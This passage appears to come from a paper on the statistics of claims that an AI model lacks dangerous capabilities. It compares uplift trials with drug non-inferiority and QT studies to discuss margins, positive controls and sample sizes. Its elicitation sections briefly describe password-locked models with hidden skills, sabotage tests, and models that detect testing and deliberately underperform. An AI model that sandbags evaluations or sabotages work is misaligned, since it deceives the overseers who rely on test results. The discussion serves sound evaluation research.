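The paper leaves the biological threshold unset until such estimates exist, but it describes what one could look like. Stronger safeguards would apply if the 90th percentile of simulated uplift in the chance of a successful attack exceeded a preset level, such as 2-fold. This would work much like an absence rule, because a model would avoid the stronger safeguards only if at least 90% of the simulations showed uplift of 2-fold or less. The 2-fold figure comes from Anthropic's trials, which compare people's scores on written protocols. Doubling a score may not double the chance of a successful attack, so this figure needs a transfer allowance too.

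FDA could not test whether streptokinase would still save as many lives as it had in the 1980s, so it had to rely on the constancy assumption. AI evaluators, by contrast, can rerun the same version of a model with better tools, or on a more realistic harmless task, and measure how much the result changes. They could base the elicitation allowance, and much of the transfer allowance, on such experiments, but no experiment on a model can supply the baseline risk or the tolerated increase.

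### The objection that the number is falsely precise

In the sensitivity table, changes that many specialists would consider plausible move the margin anywhere from 0.86 to almost 13, so a reader could reasonably conclude that 1.85 means very little. Its two decimal places make it look like a measurement, but it is mostly a chain of guesses. A developer could also work backwards, choosing allowances that produce a margin its model can pass and then presenting the result as a calculation. Debate may shift from whether a model is dangerous to whether its score is 1.8 or 1.9.

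Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, described how a team he worked with at Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it tried to combine thresholds for separate skills. Hacking would be a concern only if the model reached certain levels of skill in all of hacking, planning and social engineering (manipulating people). He called the result "really a big mess", and after months the team felt it could not defend the arguments.

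The team switched to more realistic tests of whether a model could sabotage its users' work. It measured rates in small experiments, simulated the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year of use, and worked back to a threshold. Duvenaud acknowledged that this did not settle exactly where the threshold should be. The method can also produce thresholds that are very hard to test. If a model has 200,000 interactions a year and its developer will tolerate one successful sabotage a year, the threshold is 1 in 200,000. Testers would need about 600,000 attempts without a success to show that the true rate was lower.

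Anterola and colleagues avoid the argument over where to set the margin in cybersecurity by choosing a line between zero completions and one. Uplift has no such line because no trial can show that a model adds exactly nothing, so some amount of uplift has to count as negligible.

A developer that doesn't state a margin still accepts one. A developer reassured by ten failed attempts, for example, has accepted a success rate of up to 26%. The number of attempts has set that margin, without anyone having to justify it. EMA rejects the same practice in drug trials, when companies choose a margin to suit the number of patients available.

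Vague wording also lets a developer decide what a threshold means after the tests. Anterola and colleagues describe an example from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. On its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed. On the higher one, it acknowledged that "many models already" give significant help if the wording is taken at face value. It considered that reading too literal, judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and said that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but its critics could not check its judgment against the threshold because the company itself did not accept the threshold's apparent meaning.

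Raman and colleagues argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" because evidence is scarce and the harms could be severe. The objection about false precision is a good reason to round the margin, publish the range and avoid treating 1.84 and 1.86 as different. The margin should still be a number, because critics can challenge a transfer allowance of 1.25 but have little to say about the word "conservative".

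The range of margins also helps in judging a result. If a trial gives an upper confidence bound of 1.7, the model passes at the margin of 1.85 but would fail in five of the other eight rows of the sensitivity table, so the developer's claim depends as much on its assumptions as on its data. With an upper bound of 1.1, the model would pass in every row except the one with a baseline risk of 1 in 200. Anyone disputing the claim would then have to argue that novice attacks are already several times more likely than the developer's specialists believe, or that several of the allowances are too small.

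## Checking that the test would have found the capability

A developer can justify its margin well and still clear a dangerous model, because a badly run trial can fail to detect help that the model gives. The upper confidence bound does not guard against this, since it accounts for chance differences between groups of participants but not for flaws in how the trial measured the effect.

In most trials, careless work makes it harder for investigators to get the result they want. A company trying to show that its drug beats a placebo needs patients to take their pills and doctors to measure the results accurately, because most mistakes make the drug look weaker than it is. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, observe that non-inferiority trials instead "tend to reward the careless". They imagine a trial that botches its randomization, so that half of each group gets the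 new treatment and half gets the old one. A superiority test would very probably find no difference, and nobody would approve the drug on that basis. But the new treatment would very probably pass a non-inferiority test on the same patients, however bad it was.

The same mistakes can happen in an uplift trial. Suppose a model raises novices' success on a proxy task from 20% to 40%, the developer's margin is 15 percentage points, and each group has 200 people. The model should fail. The table shows how often it would pass at the 2.5% level, using the normal approximation.

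| What goes wrong | Success without the model / with it | Chance that a superiority test detects the help | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% / 40% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Half of the people given the model never use it | 20% / 30% | 64% | 21% |
| Half of each group uses the model | 30% / 30% | 2.5% | 90% |

Recruiting more people does not help in the last case, because the interval would narrow around a difference of zero and the model would pass even more often.

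FDA's guidance on choosing control groups lists several errors that shrink the difference between treatments, and most have an equivalent in an uplift trial. Participants may ignore the model, as patients may skip their medicine. People in the comparison group may use an AI model at home, as patients may take other drugs. Some participants may already know how to do the task, which leaves the model little room to help, just as some patients would have recovered anyway.

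Erratic marking of written protocols makes an absence claim harder to support, because the scores vary more and the confidence interval widens. The FDA points out that this gives sponsors of non-inferiority trials a strong reason to measure precisely, but a much weaker reason to avoid errors that shrink differences. Random mistakes are more dangerous when results are pass or fail, because they shrink the difference between groups. If examiners misjudge one result in ten, the 40% success rate appears as 42% and the 20% rate as 26%, so a 20-point difference shrinks to 16 points.

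Regulators want evidence of assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to detect a difference of the relevant size. The FDA accepts a record of similar trials that regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones, together with signs that the new trial was as well run. Such a record is hard to establish for depression, anxiety and several other conditions, because drugs known to be effective often fail to beat a placebo. If two drugs perform alike in a trial for one of these conditions, both may have had no effect on those patients. The European Medicines Agency expects companies to plan their assessment of assay sensitivity in the protocol, and to compare missing data and departures from the protocol with those in earlier trials.

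AI developers have few earlier trials to cite. Their best option is to include a treatment known to work and check that the trial detects it. Cardiologists have done this for two decades.

### The thorough QT study

In the 1990s and early 2000s, regulators and manufacturers took several drugs off the market because they could fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. Such drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. On an electrocardiogram (ECG), the delay appears as a longer QT interval, the time from the start of the Q wave to the end of the T wave. The dangerous rhythm is far too rare to count in a small trial, so the QT interval serves as a proxy. FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) calls this proxy imperfect.

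The "thorough QT study" tests for the absence of QT lengthening, usually in healthy volunteers. According to *Cardiac Safety Investigations* (2015), it normally has four arms: the drug at its ordinary dose, the drug at a far higher dose, a placebo, and a positive control. The positive control is usually moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the QT interval slightly.

According to the FDA, drugs that lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause the dangerous rhythm. The agency requires the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to be below 10 milliseconds rather than 5, and considers this reasonable assurance that the average effect is no more than about 5. A drug with an observed effect of exactly 5 milliseconds passes only if the standard error is below about 3, since the remaining 5 milliseconds divided by 1.645 is 3.04.

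Researchers take ECGs at many times after each dose, and a drug passes only if the upper bound on its average difference from placebo is below 10 milliseconds at every time. They don't need to correct for repeated testing, because each extra measurement gives the drug another chance to fail. AI testers who try several elicitation methods can likewise require the upper bound for every method to be below the margin.

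The positive control guards against a different error. Suppose a laboratory's way of reading ECGs registers only half of any lengthening. A drug that adds 12 milliseconds then appears to add 6. If the 90% interval extends 2.2 milliseconds either side, its upper end is 8.2 and the drug passes. (The top of a two-sided 90% interval is the same as a one-sided 95% bound.) But moxifloxacin's effect would also appear at half its usual size, so the researchers would know that something was wrong.

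FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) sets two conditions. The lower bound of the control's effect must be above zero, which shows that the study can detect QT lengthening at all. The study must also be able to detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds. Researchers can show this with a control whose lower bound is above 5 milliseconds, or whose estimated effect is close to 5 and lower bound is above zero. A control with a very large effect is weaker evidence, because a crude study might detect 30 milliseconds and miss 5. In that case, researchers can look at the hours when the control's effect is smaller. The control's effect should also be about its usual size, because a smaller effect casts doubt on the whole study.

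The study reported in *Treatment with Volanesorsen, a 2′-O-Methoxyethyl-Modified Antisense Oligonucleotide Targeting APOC3 mRNA* met these conditions. Moxifloxacin's lower bound was above 5 milliseconds from one hour to ten hours after the dose. Volanesorsen was given by injection or infusion, and its largest average effect was 3.0 milliseconds, ten hours after an injection, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 5.2. The interval excludes zero, so the drug had a statistically detectable effect at that hour, but it still passed because the whole interval was well below 10 milliseconds. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 1.3 milliseconds, which gives the study about a 98% chance of detecting a true 5-millisecond effect.

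#### Replacing the control with higher doses

Companies can now often skip the thorough QT study. Instead, they take careful ECGs in the early trials that gradually raise the dose in healthy volunteers. They then fit an exposure-response model to the data from all the doses to estimate how the QT interval changes with the amount of drug in the blood. The upper bound of the modeled effect still has to be below 10 milliseconds at the highest exposure a patient is likely to reach.

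FDA does not require a positive control in such trials if the volunteers reached a high enough concentration, commonly twice the worst case in patients. Suppose the largest approved dose gives most patients a peak concentration of 100 units, but patients whose kidneys clear the drug slowly reach 250. The volunteers then need to reach about 500. If the effect is proportional to concentration, a drug that adds 10 milliseconds at 250 units would add about 20 at 500, which even a fairly insensitive study should detect. If volunteers have reached the worst case but cannot safely reach twice that level, FDA will consider supporting evidence from laboratory and animal tests.

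FDA and its partners tried the approach on drugs that had already been through thorough QT studies, and FDA's *Impact Story* reports that the results were consistent with those studies. The researchers tested five drugs known to lengthen the QT interval and one that does not, giving each to only nine volunteers, and classified all six correctly. *The Power of Phase I Studies to Detect Clinical Relevant QTc Prolongation* describes small studies simulated using data from three published trials. With nine people on the drug and six on placebo, the method missed moxifloxacin's effect less than 5% of the time, and it wrongly flagged an inactive drug also less than 5% of the time. Small studies miss weaker effects more often. In a similar simulation with ketoconazole, whose peak effect was 7.6 milliseconds, they missed the effect 25% to 30% of the time.

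Higher doses have not made the control obsolete. Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, examined 424 QT reports that the agency reviewed between 2016 and 2024. About 47% were thorough QT studies and 26% used the higher-dose substitute. Among the more recent thorough studies were 38 whose sponsors had first asked to use the substitute. FDA had refused 36 of them, most often because the volunteers' exposure was too low to waive the control. (This doesn't show how often FDA refuses overall, because most companies that got permission never ran a thorough study.)

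Cheaper tests can miss many positives. *Modelling of clinical TQT studies outcomes from preclinical cardiovascular safety pharmacology studies* reports that of 43 drugs that tested positive in thorough QT studies, 28 had shown no warning sign in laboratory and animal tests. Researchers learned this only because they had also put the drugs through the more sensitive test. AI evaluators could likewise check a quick benchmark by running a more realistic test on some of the models it had cleared.

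#### Complaints about the thorough QT study

According to FDA, companies ran about 450 thorough QT studies at a total cost of more than $1 billion, or over $2 million each. The agency has not withdrawn any new drug because of this rhythm disturbance since the studies became mandatory. But it acknowledges that the test may also flag drugs without a true risk. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval but also affect the heart in ways that steady its rhythm, and a company may stop developing such a drug after a positive result. Ji and colleagues mention concerns that the focus on the QT interval has led companies to abandon promising drugs or overlook other kinds of toxicity.

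Companies may also have become better at avoiding molecules likely to cause the problem, which could explain the absence of withdrawals. The test would still be partly responsible, since companies had good reason to avoid a positive result. But as with the diabetes rule, the absence of withdrawals doesn't show how many harmful drugs the test itself stopped.

A positive result leads to closer monitoring in later trials. It does not prove that the drug is dangerous, and FDA did not design the study to do that. A developer could likewise respond to a failed absence test by adding safeguards and testing the AI model further, without declaring that it has the capability.

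### Elicitation beyond the attacker's means

AI testers can do the equivalent of giving a far higher dose by trying harder to elicit the capability than a plausible attacker could. FDA asks for a multiple of the highest exposure expected in any patient. A developer could likewise describe the best-equipped attacker its claim covers and give its own testers more resources. If that attacker could use 100 million tokens on each attempt at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, the testers might use 200 million. They could also use a version of the model that does not refuse, fine-tune it and consult the people who built it. The more the testers' resources exceed the attacker's, the smaller the elicitation allowance can be.

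Barnett and Thiergart agree that testers may have advantages of this kind, but point out that these depend on keeping the model's weights secure. If attackers steal the weights, they can remove the refusals and fine-tune the model themselves. If the developer publishes the weights, every attacker has the same access to the model as the testers. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but may not match a state with large resources and secret expertise. A state might not bother with a model that is no better than its own specialists, but it would have reason to invest heavily in one that offers new abilities or automates attacks on a large scale.

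Testers can also look for the equivalent of an exposure-response curve by varying the token budget. If the model never finishes, the number of steps completed may be more useful for this than the completion rate. Suppose a model completes an average of 10 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. If each further tenfold increase in budget adds six steps, the model would need about 46 billion tokens to finish, which would put the attack out of reach for many attackers. However, the later steps may be easier or harder than the earlier ones. FDA similarly warns that its own models are more reliable within the range of concentrations tested than above it.

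Even a very large budget cannot replace a positive control in an AI test. The model would fail at any budget if a bug in the simulated network made the last step impossible, or if the software cut off the model's output before it could finish.

### Stronger models and human experts as controls

If a stronger model completes The Last Ones, that shows the simulation can be completed. AISI's 2026 results include such models, although AISI did not present them as controls. With the invented 30% margin, the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview fit FDA's two ways of demonstrating sensitivity. The lower bound on the newer checkpoint's completion rate is just above the margin. The original's observed rate is exactly at the margin, and its lower bound is above zero. If all the models had the same software and budget, a broken simulation is unlikely to have caused Claude Opus 4.6's ten failures.

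A control has to run alongside the model being tested, because testers often change their software. Suppose they rerun the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint as a control with each new version of their setup. If its true completion rate is 60%, it would fail all ten attempts in only about one of every 10,000 sets of ten, so ten failures would almost certainly mean the setup was at fault.

This kind of control shows that the task and the scoring work, but the testers still need separate evidence that they got the best out of the weaker model. Scaffolding that suits Mythos Preview may not suit Claude Opus 4.6. A strong model can also succeed despite poor scaffolding, as a large dose of a drug can have a visible effect in a crude study.

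A stronger model can also show how much room for improvement a test leaves. In the fine-tuning study on chemistry tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the four open models, so the tasks themselves did not limit the open models' scores.

The developer of the most capable model may have no stronger model to use as a control. Human experts can take its place if they work on the same simulation with the same tools. If the experts always succeed, they are like a control with too large an effect, and testers could impose a time limit that brings their success rate down close to the margin. This is similar to how the FDA lets researchers look at the hours when moxifloxacin's effect is weaker.

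An uplift trial can include a third group of novices who get help from a human coach. In the trial where half of each group secretly used the model, 30% of the supposedly unaided people would succeed. If coaching normally raises success from 20% to 40%, the coached group would be only 10 points ahead instead of 20, and the investigators would know that something had gone wrong. But coaching would not expose the other mistake in the table, where half the people given the model never open it, because the coached group does not use the software. A better control for that mistake is an older model known to help novices, offered in the same interface with the same instructions. Its effect will also shrink if people ignore the software.

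Adding a positive control as a third group increases the number of participants by half, but the participants don't have to be blinded to it. The FDA doesn't require trials to hide the positive control from volunteers if the people reading the ECGs don't know who took what and the procedures are otherwise the same. In an uplift trial, participants will know whether they have a coach, but the examiners who mark their work should not.

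### Planting a capability and looking for it

Researchers can test elicitation more directly by hiding a skill in a model and asking testers to find it. One way is to train the model to use the skill only when the prompt contains a secret password. The researchers know how well the model performs with the password, and the testers try to match that performance without it. Published experiments of this kind have generally found that further training recovers hidden skills more reliably than clever prompting does.

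If the model succeeds on 60% of tasks with the password and the testers reach 45%, they have recovered three quarters of its ability. The developer could use the ratio of 60 to 45, 1.33, as a measured elicitation allowance instead of relying on judgment. One planted model is not enough evidence, because even if testers find the skill in ten out of ten planted models, the one-sided 95% lower bound on their success rate is only 74%. To show with the same confidence that they would find it at least 90% of the time, they would have to succeed 29 times in a row.

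Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, provide a way to connect such results to the margin. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity and assume that a model fails every test above its true level. Below that level, the tests detect its abilities at a rate r, which they call test sensitivity. The estimate of the model's level is the most severe ability that any test detects. If r is constant, the chance that this estimate falls short of the true level by at least d units is

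exp(−r × d).

Suppose a model is exactly at the hazard threshold, and the chance that a test underestimates its level by more than d units is exp(−rd), where r is higher for more sensitive tests. If the developer wants at most a 5% chance that the estimate is below the margin, the margin has to be 3/r units below the threshold, since exp(−3) is about 0.05. That distance is 1.5 units if r is 2, but only half a unit if better elicitation raises r to 6. A less sensitive test therefore needs a stricter margin, and a test with no sensitivity cannot support any absence claim.

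Bova and colleagues think test sensitivity will usually be difficult to measure accurately. Researchers could get some of the data by planting hidden skills in a model, provided those skills resemble the ones that worry the developer. The FDA similarly recommends using a control from the same class as the drug being tested if that class is known to lengthen the QT interval. However, a skill that researchers have taught a model and then hidden may be easier to recover than one that nobody knows is there.

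A more serious problem is that a model, unlike a drug, might recognize that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. The positive control would still succeed, so the test would appear to be working. Barnett and Thiergart think further training may bring out the hidden ability if humans can supply correct examples, but not if the ability goes beyond what humans know how to do.

### When a test runs out of range

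A test can also be too easy. In June 2026, METR published estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the hours an expert would need, that it completes at a given success rate. The upper limit of the estimate was 40 hours under one scoring rule and more than 11,000 hours under another. The first estimate would have supported a claim that the model's horizon was below 100 hours, but the second would not.

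The reason is that evaluators estimate a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of increasing length and finding where it falls to, say, 50%. If the model still succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond them, and its position depends on how steeply the rate seems to be falling. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in the test. Two curves of the usual logistic shape could both pass through that point:

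| | Steeper curve | Flatter curve |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 93% | 88% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Length at which success falls to 50% | About 80 hours | About 390 hours |

Telling 93% from 88% reliably would take a few hundred 4-hour tasks. With far fewer tasks, the data are compatible with both curves and even flatter ones, so the upper limit becomes very large. Rescoring a few attempts can then change that limit a lot.

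To support a claim that a capability is absent, the test has to include tasks at least as difficult as those at the hazard threshold, and the model has to fail enough of them. Otherwise, the result is undetermined, however precisely the testers measure the model's performance on easier tasks. The developer can add harder tasks, but a task that takes experts hundreds of hours is expensive to build, and testers also have to check that someone can complete it.

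### Methods nobody tried

The most serious objection to absence claims about AI applies even if every control works. A confidence bound covers only sampling error for the methods testers tried, while "absent" seems to be a claim about every possible method. If testers try five kinds of scaffolding and the model fails all 59 attempts with each, they can say that its success rate is below 5% with each of the five, but they have no data about a sixth.

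Because of this gap, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability. They add that poor scores on the parts of a dangerous task are not conclusive either, because a model that is moderately good at each part might learn what it lacks from material in the prompt.

Statistical sampling cannot solve the problem, because it gives little information about the highest success rate that any elicitation method achieves. That rate matters because attackers look for the best method, and once somebody finds it, others can copy it. Even if researchers could list every method, draw 59 at random and see all 59 fail, they could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of methods work.

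The usual reply is to limit the claim to a stated amount of effort, such as the 100 million tokens per attempt in the invented claim about The Last Ones. Drug regulators accept similar limits. A negative thorough QT study covers exposures up to the highest that patients are likely to reach, and regulators don't ask a company to show that its drug is harmless at any dose.

The comparison with drugs works for budgets but not for methods. A higher concentration of a drug usually has a larger effect, so a study at a high concentration also covers lower ones. Similarly, a model that fails with 200 million tokens should also fail with 100 million, using the same scaffolding. Methods have no such order, and a simple idea can help more than a very large budget, as the Naptime project's gain from better scaffolding suggests. Testers who have used ten times any attacker's budget could still have missed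 a trick that needs almost no budget.

A claim limited to named methods and budgets is well supported by the statistics, but it may be too narrow to reassure anyone. Extending it to all attackers up to a certain level of resources makes it more useful, but also assumes that the testers searched at least as well as those attackers would.

Planted capabilities can give evidence of how thorough a search was, and so can a method that biologists use to count animals. Two teams work separately on the same model, and each lists the techniques that improve its performance. If the first finds 12, the second finds 10 and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. If only 2 techniques appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60, and the teams have found 20. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently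 and that all techniques are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will have read the same papers, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate of what is missing will be too low. The method is therefore more useful for warning that a search was incomplete, when the lists barely overlap, than for showing that it was thorough.

Limiting the claim works best for human misuse of a model whose weights are secure, since the developer can control which tools attackers use with it and withdraw access if someone finds a new method. It works much less well for a model with public weights, because anyone can keep working on it indefinitely. It hardly works for a misaligned model acting on its own, because limits on human attackers' time and money do not apply to it.

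Regulators also weaken a claim when they cannot verify a study's sensitivity. If a cancer drug trial has no positive control and there is no strong laboratory evidence, the FDA is reluctant to conclude that the drug has no effect on the QT interval, even if the upper bound is below 10 milliseconds. It will say only that an average effect as large as 20 milliseconds is unlikely. A developer without a working control could similarly state a higher capability level that it can rule out with reasonable confidence, and admit that it has not ruled out the lower one. If that higher level is above the hazard threshold, the developer has not supported a claim that the capability is absent.

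## How many trials an absence claim needs

A test that can detect a capability may still be too small to show that the capability is absent. The number of runs or participants limits how low the upper confidence bound can be, and an evaluator can calculate that limit before the test. The calculation is simplest when a model attempts a task alone and each attempt either succeeds or fails.

### Runs without a success

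Suppose a model succeeds on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A model with any higher success rate would fail every time in fewer than 5% of such tests. To find how many failures in a row would exclude a given rate, the evaluator solves the same equation for n:

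n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

If every run fails, an evaluator needs 29 runs to exclude a success rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. Excluding 5% takes 59 runs, and excluding 1% takes 299. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 59 runs of The Last Ones would use 5.9 billion tokens.

If an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three, from "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983). The exact bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the shortcut works because the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for more than 30 patients and reminded surgeons of it because some were claiming zero mortality in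 their series of operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can exclude only a death rate above about 3%. For ten runs the rule gives 30%, but the exact bound is 26%.

The usual normal approximation is useless when no trial succeeds, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* recommends the exact binomial distribution when there are zero or only a few events.

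The exact method also works when the model sometimes succeeds. With k successes, the upper bound is the success rate at which a model would have k or fewer successes 5% of the time. The table shows how many runs an evaluator needs to exclude each rate, depending on the number of successes. The last column gives the chance that a model with a true success rate of 1% passes at a 5% margin.

| Successes allowed | Runs to exclude 10% | Runs to exclude 5% | Runs to exclude 1% | Chance that a model with a 1% rate passes at the 5% margin |
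|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 | 93% |

At a 5% margin, 59 runs is therefore the smallest test that can pass, because with fewer runs even zero successes leaves the result undetermined. It is a good plan only if the developer expects no successes at all. A model with a true success rate of 1%, far below the margin, would succeed at least once and so fail the test almost half the time. The published negative findings that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi call underpowered have this kind of problem. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive power curves, which give the chance of passing for every possible true rate and would let evaluators find the problem in advance.

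The number of runs needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches the margin. If a model succeeds on 4% of runs, it takes about 2,700 runs to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 5%. Similarly, UK AISI thinks arguments that a system is too incapable to be dangerous are good for systems with low enough capabilities, but that confidence in them should fall as test results approach the threshold.

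### A Bayesian objection

Some statisticians think the upper bound ignores useful prior knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reuses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists' usual contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has had one. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new risk at 1.8%, which is 12 times the old risk. But if a doctor already expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, then after seeing the 167 patients the doctor should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%.

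This criticism is fair for contrast agents, because doctors have long experience with a similar product. AI developers have less to go on, since a new model can do things its predecessors could not. Before 2026 no model had completed The Last Ones, so expectations based on earlier models would have been far too low for Claude Mythos Preview. A supposedly neutral prior, or starting opinion, does not help. Winkler and colleagues show that after ten failures, commonly used neutral priors can put the 95% limit anywhere from near zero to 24%, so a developer could choose the prior that gave the answer it wanted.

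Winkler and colleagues also warn that a conservative bound can stop being conservative when used in a further calculation, such as one of uplift. Suppose none of 60 unaided novices completes a task and 15% of those with the model do. The upper bound on the unaided rate is about 5%, and dividing 15% by that bound gives a 3-fold uplift. But if the true unaided rate is 0.5%, the uplift is 30-fold. An evaluator should calculate the upper bound on the ratio itself, not divide by the upper bound on the unaided rate.

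### Stopping early, or carrying on

Extending a test after a success gives the model a second chance to pass. An evaluator who plans 59 runs and sees one success will be tempted to do another 34, because one success in 93 would also exclude a 5% rate. With this extension, a model whose true rate is 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing after 59 runs and a further 2.6% chance of passing after 93, for a total of about 7.5%. If the evaluator would also continue to 124 runs after a second success, the total rises to about 9%.

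Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer a procedure that allows such repeated looks, building on Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each run, the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio, the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Suppose the margin is 5% and the developer believes the true success rate is about 1%. The ratio is then the probability of the results at a 1% rate divided by their probability at a 5% rate. Each failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

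The evaluator declares the capability absent when the ratio reaches 20, and stops without that conclusion when it falls below about 0.1. With no successes, the ratio reaches 20 after 73 runs. Each success adds 40 runs, so a model with one success needs 113 runs, and a model with two needs 153. But two successes in the first 25 runs push the ratio below the lower limit and end the test.

With these settings, a model with a true rate of 1% passes about 94% of the time, after an average of roughly 108 runs. That is about 30% fewer than the 153 runs needed by the fixed test with nearly the same power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report reductions of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. But a model that never succeeds needs 73 runs, compared with 59 under the fixed plan that allows no successes, and by chance a model may need more than 153.

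*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on testing automated driving, points out that Wald's error guarantees are exact only at the two rates named in advance. The more important guarantee for an absence claim still holds above 5%, because a model with a higher rate is even less likely to pass than one at exactly 5%. The test is weaker between the two rates, where a model with a rate of 2.5% would pass only about half the time.

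The threshold of 20 also protects evaluators who did not plan exactly when to stop. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier per run is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1,

so the ratio has no tendency to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. *Safe Testing* (2019) develops a general theory of such quantities, called E-variables. Testers can multiply the results of successive batches together and decide after each batch whether to run another, and the probability of a false claim stays below the chosen level. This would suit a developer whose budget or release date changes during testing. The evaluator still has to count every run, because dropping an awkward batch would break the guarantee.

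### Reruns of the same task

All these calculations assume independent runs. Evaluators often get many runs by repeating a few tasks, and these repetitions provide little evidence about untested tasks.

Suppose a model attempts ten hacking tasks 30 times each and fails all 300 runs. If the runs were independent, they would rule out a success rate of 1% or higher. But a model that always solves a tenth of all tasks and never solves the rest would still have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten, if the evaluator picked them at random. The 300 runs therefore provide little more information about the share of tasks the model can solve than ten observations would. The upper bound on that share is 26%, however many times each task is repeated.

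Repeated runs of one task can still support a claim about that task. If each run starts afresh, 59 failures in 59 runs of The Last Ones exclude a 5% success rate on it. Whoever writes the claim has to decide whether it covers one task or the broader capability.

Most benchmarks fall between these extremes, because their writers produce many prompts from a smaller number of templates. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

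1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. If the model fails on all of them, the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%. In the hacking example the correlation is 1, the design effect is 30, and the 300 runs shrink to ten.

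Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the correlation itself where clustering matters. Kaur's example comes from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the company tested 328 prompts and found four for which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The report therefore omits the share of responses that are harmful, which matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

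If an expert attacker sends a model 100 messages, adjusting each one after reading the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A new trial means starting again with a different expert or a new random seed. Counting each message as a separate trial would overstate the sample size a hundredfold.

Even many independent tasks represent only the set they came from. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model's score on a standardized set predicts its score on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from such sets. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user questions. On a scale of similarity in wording, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real questions. The users were mostly asking ordinary questions, so this comparison does not show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of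 no large public collection of real attacks.

A limited set of tests may sometimes be enough to support a claim about a whole family of tasks. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski give mathematical conditions for this in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. They find that, for a model tested in several environments, the number of tests needed depends on the χ²-radius, a statistical measure of spread. To apply such a result, a developer would have to describe the whole family, which is difficult when attackers choose the tasks.

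### Trials with people

Each observation in an uplift trial is a person, so the required sample size is harder to reach. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want safety researchers to prioritize such human-centered studies over static benchmarks and red teaming.

The margin of 1.85 from the worked example is a ratio, so the calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio of success rates. In a group of n people who succeed at rate p, the variance of the logarithm of the observed rate is approximately (1 − p)/(np). The variances of the two groups add. To have a given chance of passing, the trial needs

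n per group = (z_α + z_β)² × [(1 − p₀)/p₀ + (1 − p₁)/p₁] / (ln margin − ln true ratio)²,

where p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it. For a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and 80% power, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

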